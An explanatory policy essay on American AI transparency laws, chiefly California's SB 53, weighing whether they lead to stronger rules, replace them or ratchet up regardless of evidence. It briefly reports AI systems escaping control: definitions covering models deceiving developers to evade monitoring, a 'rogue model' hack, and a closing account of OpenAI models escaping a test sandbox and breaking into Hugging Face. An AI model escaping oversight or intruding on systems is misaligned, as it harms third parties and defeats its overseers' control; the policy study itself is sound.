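# Observable signs of whether AI transparency laws are stepping stones, substitutes or ratchets

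## What the laws require and what is predicted of them

AI transparency laws mainly require AI developers to publish and report information and to follow their own stated safety practices. Developers do not need anyone's approval to release a model. In September 2025, California enacted the first American law of this kind for the most advanced AI systems, and New York and Illinois followed. These laws apply to the few companies that train "frontier models", the largest general-purpose systems of their time. They address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

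These laws require little compared with what legislators first proposed, and much of the dispute about them concerns what comes next. Some people expect a modest law to lead to stronger, better-informed ones. Others expect it to be passed instead of stronger laws, or fear that rules will accumulate whether or not anyone finds evidence of danger.

### How California arrived at SB 53

California first attempted a stronger bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to turn off the models they controlled and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists annual audits by independent assessors, a 72-hour deadline for reporting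 incidents, and penalties of up to 10% of computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

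Newsom then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and called its approach "trust but verify". Wiener revised a smaller bill, SB 53, based on the recommendations. His July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the new duties as turning into law what leading developers had already promised voluntarily.

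Legislators narrowed the bill again before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from 11 September, describes it as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and lists the amendments that answered opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from 100 million dollars to 500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the weakening followed lobbying by the tech industry. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

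### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue, including that of their affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

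The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

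The duties are as follows:

- A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, the document in which it states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten topics. They include the capability thresholds that the developer watches for, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its security for model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The developer must review the framework every year, and must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.
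- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For most of them this means basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
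- Large frontier developers must send the same office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential.
- Frontier developers may not silence or punish employees who work on the risk of critical incidents and who disclose a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such disclosures.

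Only large frontier developers face a penalty for breaking the publishing and reporting rules. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to 1 million dollars per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A large developer that breaks its own framework is liable in the same way as one that never publishes a framework.

That makes the framework central to the law, and the developer decides what goes into it. The Assembly committee's staff noted that the bill sets no particular standards and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could therefore lawfully declare that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. A company that had promised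 more could withdraw the promise by publishing a new version of its framework.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Three of its four branches require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury after a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

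Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents from January 2027, in anonymous and aggregated form, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' disclosures. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who and what the law covers. Outsiders will see much less than state officials, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, and it preempts city and county rules on the same subject.

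### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 share with SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on the other two, though it also requires developers to undergo third-party audits. None of the three laws requires developers to have safety practices adequate to the risk, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* finds the same gap in every current proposal.

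The text of the European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, and the European Commission has indicated that it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

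### The stepping-stone prediction

A modest law is a stepping stone if it makes stronger, better-informed rules more likely, through either the information it reveals or the capacity it builds. For example, a town council that has argued for years over a traffic light might agree to start by counting the cars that use the road. A year later, the council knows how many cars pass and employs someone who can interpret the figures.

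*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest statement of this view for AI. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the grounds for those practices. Public bodies check the companies' claims and get better at checking, and legislators then know more when they write the next law. The report argues that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in American AI governance. It calls on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and to ensure that the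 government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), who also co-wrote the Carnegie report, had already taken this view in October 2025, soon after Newsom signed SB 53. Their *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* called the law a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly describes California's path as starting with structured transparency and building an evidence base from it.

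Newsom's veto is probably the best argument for the prediction. He rejected strong rules partly because he thought the evidence for them was missing. Disclosure addresses that objection, because a governor can no longer cite missing evidence if developers' own reports show a growing danger.

This prediction calls for some caution because two of the people making it have a stake in SB 53's success, though they also know the law unusually well. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, co-led the working group whose advice the law carries out, and has since moved to Anthropic, which the law regulates. Another co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The statute itself supports the prediction less than one might expect. The Legislature wrote in its findings that "additional legislation may be needed", but it was referring to models from smaller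 companies or from behind the frontier, so such legislation would widen the law without necessarily strengthening it.

In his October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. He belongs only loosely with this group, because his reason for starting with transparency is also a reason to stay there if AI keeps changing that fast.

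### The substitution prediction

A modest law is a substitute if it makes stronger rules less likely, whether by using up political effort, serving as a reason to stop, or displacing other law. Similarly, a landlord who puts a "wet floor" sign under a leaking pipe has done something useful, but the tenants may then complain less and he may put off calling a plumber.

In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 a good first step for California but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. Newsom himself had said that the bill "does a little, not enough". The group argues that Congress is much slower than California to correct a weak law. California passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, so a weak state law can serve as a first draft. Congress can take years to amend a statute even when most members agree that it needs amending. The same text could therefore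 be a stepping stone in California but hold back stronger rules if Congress adopted it, especially if the federal version also overrode state laws. The group says a federal copy of SB 53 would lack a way to verify that companies keep their commitments, minimum standards for those commitments, an agency with the power to update the rules, and authority to act in an emergency.

Federal proposals have since made the worry more concrete. According to the Cato Institute's summary, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combines transparency mandates with preemption of some state laws. The Institute for Law & AI describes Trahan as a past supporter of strong AI oversight who accepted broad preemption as a compromise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's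 plan for a federal law specifies preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the plan depends. Some writers would accept transparency as the main new duty for a long time. *Be It Enacted*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes a federal disclosure requirement for frontier developers and would leave liability to existing common law for the next few years, perhaps much longer.

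Disclosure laws can substitute for stricter rules without any action by Congress. In *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, written for a Georgetown University institute, Nebhnani asks whether disclosure will become the most the law requires, pacifying critics and protecting the status quo. She points to a pattern across California's 2025 laws. By her account, the state required companion chatbots to have user notices and safety protocols in place of a stricter bill that would have kept the chatbots from minors unless they were proven safe. Her main concern is that if the state offices that receive the reports cannot evaluate them, the reports will have no effect, but politicians will still be able to point to the law. David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told her that SB 53's effectiveness will depend on whether three state bodies have the means to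 assess what developers send them.

In both versions, it is hard to identify what the law substitutes for. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047 when Wiener expanded SB 53. If the real alternative in 2025 was no California law at all, SB 53 displaced nothing when it passed, however weak it looks compared with SB 1047. The prediction therefore has to be that SB 53 prevents a stronger rule from passing in later years.

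### The ratchet prediction

A modest law starts a ratchet if legislators then tighten it regardless of the evidence of risk and rarely reverse the changes. Expense rules in many offices follow a similar pattern. An office requires a manager's signature for expenses above $500, then above $200, then above $50, even though it hasn't caught more people cheating, and it never removes a signature requirement.

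Among named authors, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, comes closest to this view. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (Thierer, 2025), given to a House subcommittee eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53, he counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He argued that because AI companies serve a national market, they end up following whichever large state is strictest. He also said states were importing European-style rules, and objected that such rules treat developers as guilty of some theoretical future crime, which is close to saying that the rules do not wait for evidence.

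In his argument, each state chooses how strict to be, and a company follows the strictest state's rules rather than build fifty versions of its model, so that state sets the national level. Any state can raise the level by passing a stricter law, but only the strictest can lower it, and then only to the level of the second strictest. Rules would therefore tend to get stricter even if every legislature were as willing to loosen them as to tighten them.

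The record Thierer cites is more mixed. Colorado's legislators had voted to delay their AI law because of its costs and confusing provisions, so states do sometimes back down. Pending bills are also a poor measure of rules in force. Nebhnani reports that California enacted eleven of the 33 privacy and AI bills introduced there in 2025. Thierer also doesn't fully hold the ratchet view. He never uses the word, and he told the subcommittee that Congress could consider light federal rules on AI safety, including new transparency requirements. Londono (2026) makes a related argument in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and he wants one federal statute that preempts them. He objects to rules differing from state to state, which could happen without the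 rules getting any tighter.

Thierer's remedy, federal preemption, is also what Americans for Responsible Innovation fears. If Congress passed a disclosure law modelled on SB 53 and barred the states from going further, Thierer could see it as ending the upward pressure from California and New York, while the advocacy group would see a weak rule locked in place of a strong one. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in the summer of 2025 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but Wiener has since told The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that the push for preemption "keeps coming back".

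## Stating the predictions so that evidence can separate them

Counting stricter laws will not show which prediction is right. The stepping-stone and ratchet predictions are both that stricter laws will follow. The substitution prediction is that stronger rules will not pass, which leaves no law to observe.

The Illinois law, which adds audits to the model set by California and New York, is weak evidence for any of the three views because all of them can easily explain it. A believer in stepping stones can say that Illinois learned from the two earlier laws and filled a gap. A believer in the ratchet can say that the third state went further than the first two, as expected. Even a believer in substitution can say that Illinois copied a disclosure law when it could have required adequate safety practices.

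Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) held two of the predictions at once. In *California SB 1047*, written in August 2024 after amendments had weakened the bill, they hoped it would become a foundation for later rules. They also feared that legislators would neglect AI in future sessions in the belief that SB 1047 "took care of all that". Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither the hope nor the fear was tested. But an observer could see the effect they feared if a legislator rejected a new bill and gave the old law as the reason.

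The explanations become testable when they make claims about events that might not happen:

- A transparency law is a stepping stone if legislators later pass a stronger rule, rely on information or expertise that the first law produced, and aim the rule at the danger this information revealed. The claim fails if they would have passed the same rule without it.
- It is a substitute if a stronger rule had a real chance and failed because decision-makers thought the existing law sufficient, had spent their political effort on it, or could not legally go beyond it. The claim fails if the stronger rule lacked support anyway.
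- It starts a ratchet if legislators tighten it over several rounds whether or not the evidence of risk has grown, and keep duties that have proved useless. One round of tightening is too little to establish this.
- It has no effect if later rules, or their absence, would have been much the same without it, because incidents, elections or new AI capabilities drove events.

### What separates the predictions

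If a law is working as a stepping stone, the sponsors of the next law should be able to name something they learned because of it. This can be hard to check. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its text before final passage, opens with definitions and has no findings explaining what persuaded the legislators, so an observer has to look at hearings, committee analyses and sponsors' statements.

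Such statements can't be taken at face value, because politicians choose the reasons they give. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, a guide to drawing conclusions about single historical cases, Fairfield and Charman (2017) advise treating the evidence as "source S stated X" and asking how likely the source would be to state it under each explanation. A senator who has wanted audits since 2024 would readily quote an alarming transparency report in 2027, so the same quotation would be much better evidence that the report changed something if it came from a senator who had opposed audits.

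The content of the new rule is harder to fake. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even one the company has found in a system already in use. If the published reports showed companies finding such risks and releasing their models anyway, a duty to reduce the risks would fit that evidence. Extending the publishing duties to much smaller companies would not, because the reports would contain no evidence about those companies. Under the ratchet explanation, legislators add whatever is easiest to pass, so any match between the new rule and the evidence would be a coincidence.

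Stepping stones and ratchets differ most clearly when the evidence is reassuring. A legislature that learns from evidence will sometimes find that a duty is pointless, and should then remove it. SB 53 provides a regular test, because the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law every year, starting by 1 January 2027. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, on Public.Law, reproduces the requirement that these recommendations be based on recent evidence. They could propose narrowing the law as well as widening it. If training runs of 10^26 operations become ordinary, keeping the law aimed at the frontier would mean raising the threshold and freeing some developers from their duties. If the department recommended this and the legislature agreed, that would suggest the law is not a ratchet, while refusal year after year would strongly suggest that it is.

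The reason for loosening a rule also matters. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that Newsom signed a bill delaying the California AI Transparency Act, a separate law due to take effect in January 2026. The delay is weak evidence against the idea that rules only tighten. It would be a sign of learning only if legislators had acted on evidence about the law's costs or benefits, but they may have just given in to lobbying or accepted that companies weren't ready.

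The most useful evidence for substitution is someone citing the existing law as a reason to oppose a stronger one, but how much this shows depends heavily on who says it. In its analysis of the July 2025 version of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded critics' view that the evidence was still too limited to justify regulation. Those critics would probably oppose a stronger bill with or without SB 53, so if they argue in 2027 that SB 53 is enough, they will be giving a new reason for the same position. A former supporter of stronger rules who makes that argument has changed position, and SB 53 may be the reason.

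It also matters whether anyone had grounds for a stronger rule. If several years of reports are reassuring and the legislature leaves SB 53 alone, the law may have informed legislators well without leading to anything stricter. That outcome would not fit the stepping-stone prediction, but recording it as substitution would be a mistake.

A law's origins do little to show which prediction is right. Both accept that California gave up stricter rules and settled for disclosure. They disagree about whether legislators then find it easier or harder to pass stricter rules later.

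### When something else drives the law

Several events in Congress during 2026 could have happened even if California had never passed SB 53, which is why the no-effect explanation deserves a place beside the other three. In July, after a hack by a rogue model, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, and people with knowledge of the talks said an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated it (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*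 (Solender, 2026) presented their push as a product of alarm about AI.

The same goes for Congress's failure to act. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to President Trump's continued opposition to regulation. Dougherty reported that Governor Pritzker, when signing the Illinois law, blamed politicians who were "captive to special interests". Pritzker was making a partisan point, but both accounts explain the lack of federal rules without referring to the state laws. To show substitution, one would have to find members of Congress who held back because California had already acted.

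How legislators learned of an incident helps show whether the transparency law contributed to their response. If they know of it only because a developer had to report it, the law contributed, even if they voted because of frightening headlines. If the victim or a journalist revealed it, the law may have contributed nothing. The reports are confidential, so outsiders will often struggle to tell how legislators found out.

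Another check is to compare states with and without a transparency law. If both respond to the same incident with similar bills at a similar pace, the existing law probably made little difference. But states influence each other. Singer and Phillips-Robins observed that many states wait for another to set a precedent and then adapt its bill. They also expected SB 53 to help supporters of the RAISE Act, who could argue that New York should at least match California. California's law has therefore affected states with no law of their own, so the comparison will understate its effects.

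The no-effect explanation can also be partly right. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds and the same three routes to harm as California's, which is very hard to explain if SB 53 had no influence. Yet public alarm could still explain why Illinois legislated in 2026. Fairfield and Charman suggest dividing mixed causes into mutually exclusive explanations. In their example, presidents abandon protectionist promises either to serve voters or to enrich themselves, and the five possible explanations range from predominantly one motive, through an equal mixture, to predominantly the other. An observer could divide the causes of a new AI law in the same way, from "almost entirely disclosures" to "almost entirely incidents". The categories will be rough, but using them keeps the observer from crediting SB 53 with a whole law because it supplied some of the wording.

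### Why the answer can differ by place and time

A single law can have different effects at different levels of government. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois reserved the regulation of AI to the state. Chicago therefore cannot pass a stricter rule, so for cities the law is already a substitute in the legal sense, even if it later encourages further legislation in Illinois or other states. Federal adoption could have a similar effect on the states, as Americans for Responsible Innovation fears.

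Comparisons between countries are of limited help here because neither the European Union nor China began with disclosure alone. The EU combined disclosure with a duty to reduce risks. China requires companies to register algorithms and undergo security assessments, and Brookings calls China's approach more prescriptive and centralised than California's. If either adopted stricter rules, we would learn little about what disclosure alone leads to.

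The answer may also change over time. In September 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that AI companies opposed SB 53 as the first step down a slippery slope, and that the White House saw it as another reason for a federal block on state AI rules. Both further state regulation and a federal block could follow. States might tighten their laws for three years, and Congress might then react by overriding them with something weaker. The state laws would look like stepping stones or ratchets in the second year but like substitutes in the fifth.

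A testable claim therefore has to name a place, a period and a particular stronger rule. For example, "SB 53 is a stepping stone" is too vague to check, but "By the end of 2029, California will require developers to reduce risks of a kind that their own reports revealed" could clearly turn out to be false. How long to wait is a separate question.

### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

Most evidence about these laws will fit several explanations to some degree. The likelihood ratio measures how much the evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is true. Fairfield and Charman recommend imagining a world where the first explanation is correct, asking how surprising the evidence would be there, and then doing the same for the rival.

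Bayes' rule shows how to combine the ratio with what one believed before. In its odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds compare how likely two explanations are before the new evidence, and posterior odds compare them afterwards. Suppose a new bill addresses a weakness that developers' reports have just exposed. In this invented example, the chance of such a bill is 60% if SB 53 is a stepping stone and 20% if it has started a ratchet.

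If the bill has a 60% probability under the stepping-stone view and a 20% probability under the ratchet view, the likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 20% = 3. The bill therefore raises the odds of stepping stone to ratchet from 1:1 to 3:1.

If stepping stone and ratchet were the only possibilities, the probability of a stepping stone would have risen from 50% to 75%. The mere fact that a state has passed a stricter law barely changes the odds, because both explanations predict it and the likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

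The likelihood ratio depends on which rival explanation is used for comparison. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder suspect whose glove is found at the scene. The glove is strong evidence of guilt if the only other possible killer is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other possible killer is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. They therefore object to testing an explanation against its mere negation. "SB 53 is not a stepping stone" could mean that the law is a substitute, that it is a ratchet, or that it has no effect, and a new audit requirement would be surprising if the law is a substitute but not if it is a ratchet.

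Nobody can measure these probabilities, and Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that assigning numbers to qualitative evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness. People can still use the numbers to find where they disagree. Two observers who reach opposite conclusions about Illinois may find that they differ on a single number, such as the probability that its legislators would have required audits if no developer had published anything. Combining many pieces of evidence takes more care, since they often overlap.

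### Four tests from process tracing

In political science, process tracing is the close study of evidence within a single case to find out what caused an outcome. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sets out four tests, building on categories Stephen Van Evera formulated in 1997. The tests differ in whether an explanation must pass them to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

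Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible but can't settle whether it is true. For example, Illinois's emergency management agency must report every year from 2029 and may recommend updates to the law. Legislators who intended to learn from the law would include such a clause, but others might include it just because they were following another state's bill, so it favours the stepping-stone prediction only slightly.

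A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to stay in contention. For example, mandatory disclosures could have given Illinois the idea of auditing developers only if the disclosures came before the idea. That explanation fails because SB 53's disclosure duties began only in January 2026. SB 1047 and an earlier version of SB 53 had already contained audit duties, and in October 2025 Singer and Phillips-Robins described a Republican-sponsored bill in Michigan that also proposed third-party audits. The more modest claim that disclosures in 2026 persuaded Illinois legislators to adopt an old idea passes the test, but it could still be false.

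A smoking gun is evidence that would be very unlikely unless the explanation were correct. For example, a committee chair who voted for SB 1047 and later sponsored an audit bill might then block the audit bill and write privately to a colleague that SB 53 has made it unnecessary. Her letter would be hard to explain without substitution. The absence of such a letter would weaken the substitution explanation only slightly, because legislators who lose interest in a subject rarely write down why.

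A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Suppose a group of legislators rejects a duty to reduce risks because they have seen no evidence that companies release models with serious unsolved problems. During a quiet period, with no major incident or election, mandatory reports provide that evidence. The legislators cite the reports and vote for the duty, in a bill that also repeals a different duty the reports have shown to be useless. This would almost eliminate the ratchet, substitution and no-effect explanations. Collier notes that single tests this strong are rare in social science, but that researchers may get the same result by combining several weaker ones.

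The category of a piece of evidence depends on what else one knows. Collier's example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which a horse trainer is found dead with an odd surgical knife. The knife is a smoking gun for his plan to injure the horse if such knives are extremely rare, but a straw in the wind if they are only somewhat unusual. Similarly, the chair's letter would be much weaker evidence if she had recently accepted a job with an AI company.

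Fairfield and Charman consider the four categories unnecessary, because evidence varies by degree. They criticise a published example of a smoking gun in which the evidence had a 20% probability under the favoured explanation and 5% otherwise. That is a likelihood ratio of only 4, whereas they suggest calling evidence decisive at around 1,000. The names are still convenient for describing what kind of evidence to look for, as long as readers don't treat a ratio of 4 as proof.

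### What each explanation predicts

An observer can look at five kinds of sign: follow-on bills, enforcement, the scope of the agencies involved, legislative fatigue (legislators becoming less willing to take up AI safety again after passing a law) and the conduct of developers. No single kind is enough to distinguish between every pair of explanations.

The number of follow-on bills, the growth of an agency's powers and continued legislative effort cannot distinguish a stepping stone from a ratchet until the evidence gives legislators a reason to cut something. A decline in legislative effort could reflect either substitution or no effect, unless legislators in comparable states without a transparency law stay active.

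A lack of enforcement is even less informative. It is consistent with a substitute that nobody intends to enforce, a law that makes no difference, or a stepping stone that companies are complying with.

Developer conduct is weak evidence for telling substitutes and ratchets apart. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that reporting may become a formality, with large developers filing quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed. Such empty paperwork could come from a substitute that exists mainly for show or from a ratchet that adds duties whether or not they are useful. Better conduct also can't distinguish a stepping stone from a law with no effect if developers outside the law are improving just as quickly.

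| Sign | Stepping stone | Substitute | Ratchet | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-on bills | Legislators tighten rules where disclosures reveal danger and loosen them where duties prove useless | Stronger bills with real support fail, and former supporters cite the existing law | Legislators tighten rules repeatedly without new evidence and rarely reverse them | Bills follow incidents, elections and new capabilities, with or without an earlier law |
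| Enforcement | Officials investigate serious breaches, and legislators use what they find | Officials rarely act, but politicians cite the law as proof of oversight | Penalties and cases grow even when breaches are trivial | Cases depend on scandals, budgets and the attorney general's priorities |
| Agency scope | Staff and powers grow where reports expose a gap, and unneeded powers lapse | The agency stays too small to evaluate what it receives | Powers grow whatever the reports contain and do not shrink | Powers follow the state's general budget and politics |
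| Legislative fatigue | Committees return to the subject when reports give them cause | Interest falls after the law passes, especially among former supporters | Interest stays high even when reports are reassuring | Interest rises and falls with the news, at the same pace in states without a law |
| Developer conduct | Reports become more specific, and officials learn from them about real weaknesses | Companies do the minimum and cite compliance when opposing stronger rules | Paperwork grows with each new duty, with little gain in safety | Conduct follows competition, customers and incidents, including at developers outside the law |

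## Checking whether the required disclosures carry useful information

The disclosures SB 53 requires can inform later laws only if they contain useful information and reach people with the power to change the law, so it makes sense to check for both before counting follow-on bills or penalties. If no useful information reaches those people, the law could still be a stepping stone by building the state's expertise, but that is not the main way its supporters describe it working.

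Developers publish some of the information on their websites and send the rest in confidence to California's Office of Emergency Services, which passes part of it to the Legislature and the governor. Useful facts can be left out at every stage.

### What the public can read

SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows a developer to redact its published framework and transparency reports where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

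State officials have no right to read the full version, as Winshell noted in the San Francisco Public Press, although SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to it. SB 53 requires companies to justify leaving out sensitive information. The state Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thought even this rule went too far and argued that companies should not have to disclose such information at all, according to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

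Developers must publish a transparency report only when they release a model to outsiders, so they can use a model internally for months without reporting on it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect that internal models will usually be more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. If they are right, public reports will lag behind the models that outsiders have most reason to worry about.

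Nobody routinely checks whether the published documents are accurate. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. A framework therefore shows what a company has committed to, but not whether it is keeping those commitments.

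### What the state receives

The confidential channel is open, and the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page on the Office of Emergency Services' website links to a portal for reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of risk from internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a company attacked by someone else's model doesn't have to wait for the developer to report it. The office must review developers' incident reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

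An incident report under SB 53 can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether the event involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A company may know no more than that by the 15-day deadline, and the business groups complained that the facts might still be unclear by then. But a developer that learns more later doesn't have to amend its report, though it may, and the law gives the office no power to demand details.

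The summaries of internal-use risk could be more informative, because they can cover models the public has never seen. But a developer only has to summarise the assessments it has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on risk assessments and the law sets no minimum for them, a company has an incentive to assess less, or less rigorously. SB 53 limits this incentive only slightly, by requiring the developer to follow what its own framework says about internal use.

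### What reaches the Legislature

The office and the attorney general may forward individual incident reports and employees' disclosures to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 does not list internal-use summaries among the documents they may forward, and the office's annual report covers only critical safety incidents, so the law sets out no way for the summaries to reach legislators.

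The annual reports will be anonymous and aggregated, and the office must also leave out anything that would compromise those same interests. Winshell counted only five companies subject to the law in September 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. With so few, a description detailed enough to be useful might identify the company.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. An incident report might describe an unfixed security flaw, and the Legislature found that publishing such reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The business groups also feared that criminals or foreign adversaries would try to steal the internal-use summaries from the office. These are stronger reasons to withhold documents from the public than from a few legislators who could read them in confidence.

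A federal reporting rule could eventually replace reporting to California altogether. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule at least as strict as SB 53's reporting requirements, and a developer that opts to follow that rule then satisfies California's requirements, even if the rule doesn't require any report to the state. This would spare companies from reporting twice, and the committee's staff thought it might lay the groundwork for a national standard. But California's legislators would then depend on federal officials to tell them what the companies had reported.

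### The Hugging Face incident

The first prominent test of the reporting rules came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

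Assemblymembers discussed the incident at a hearing on 10 August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

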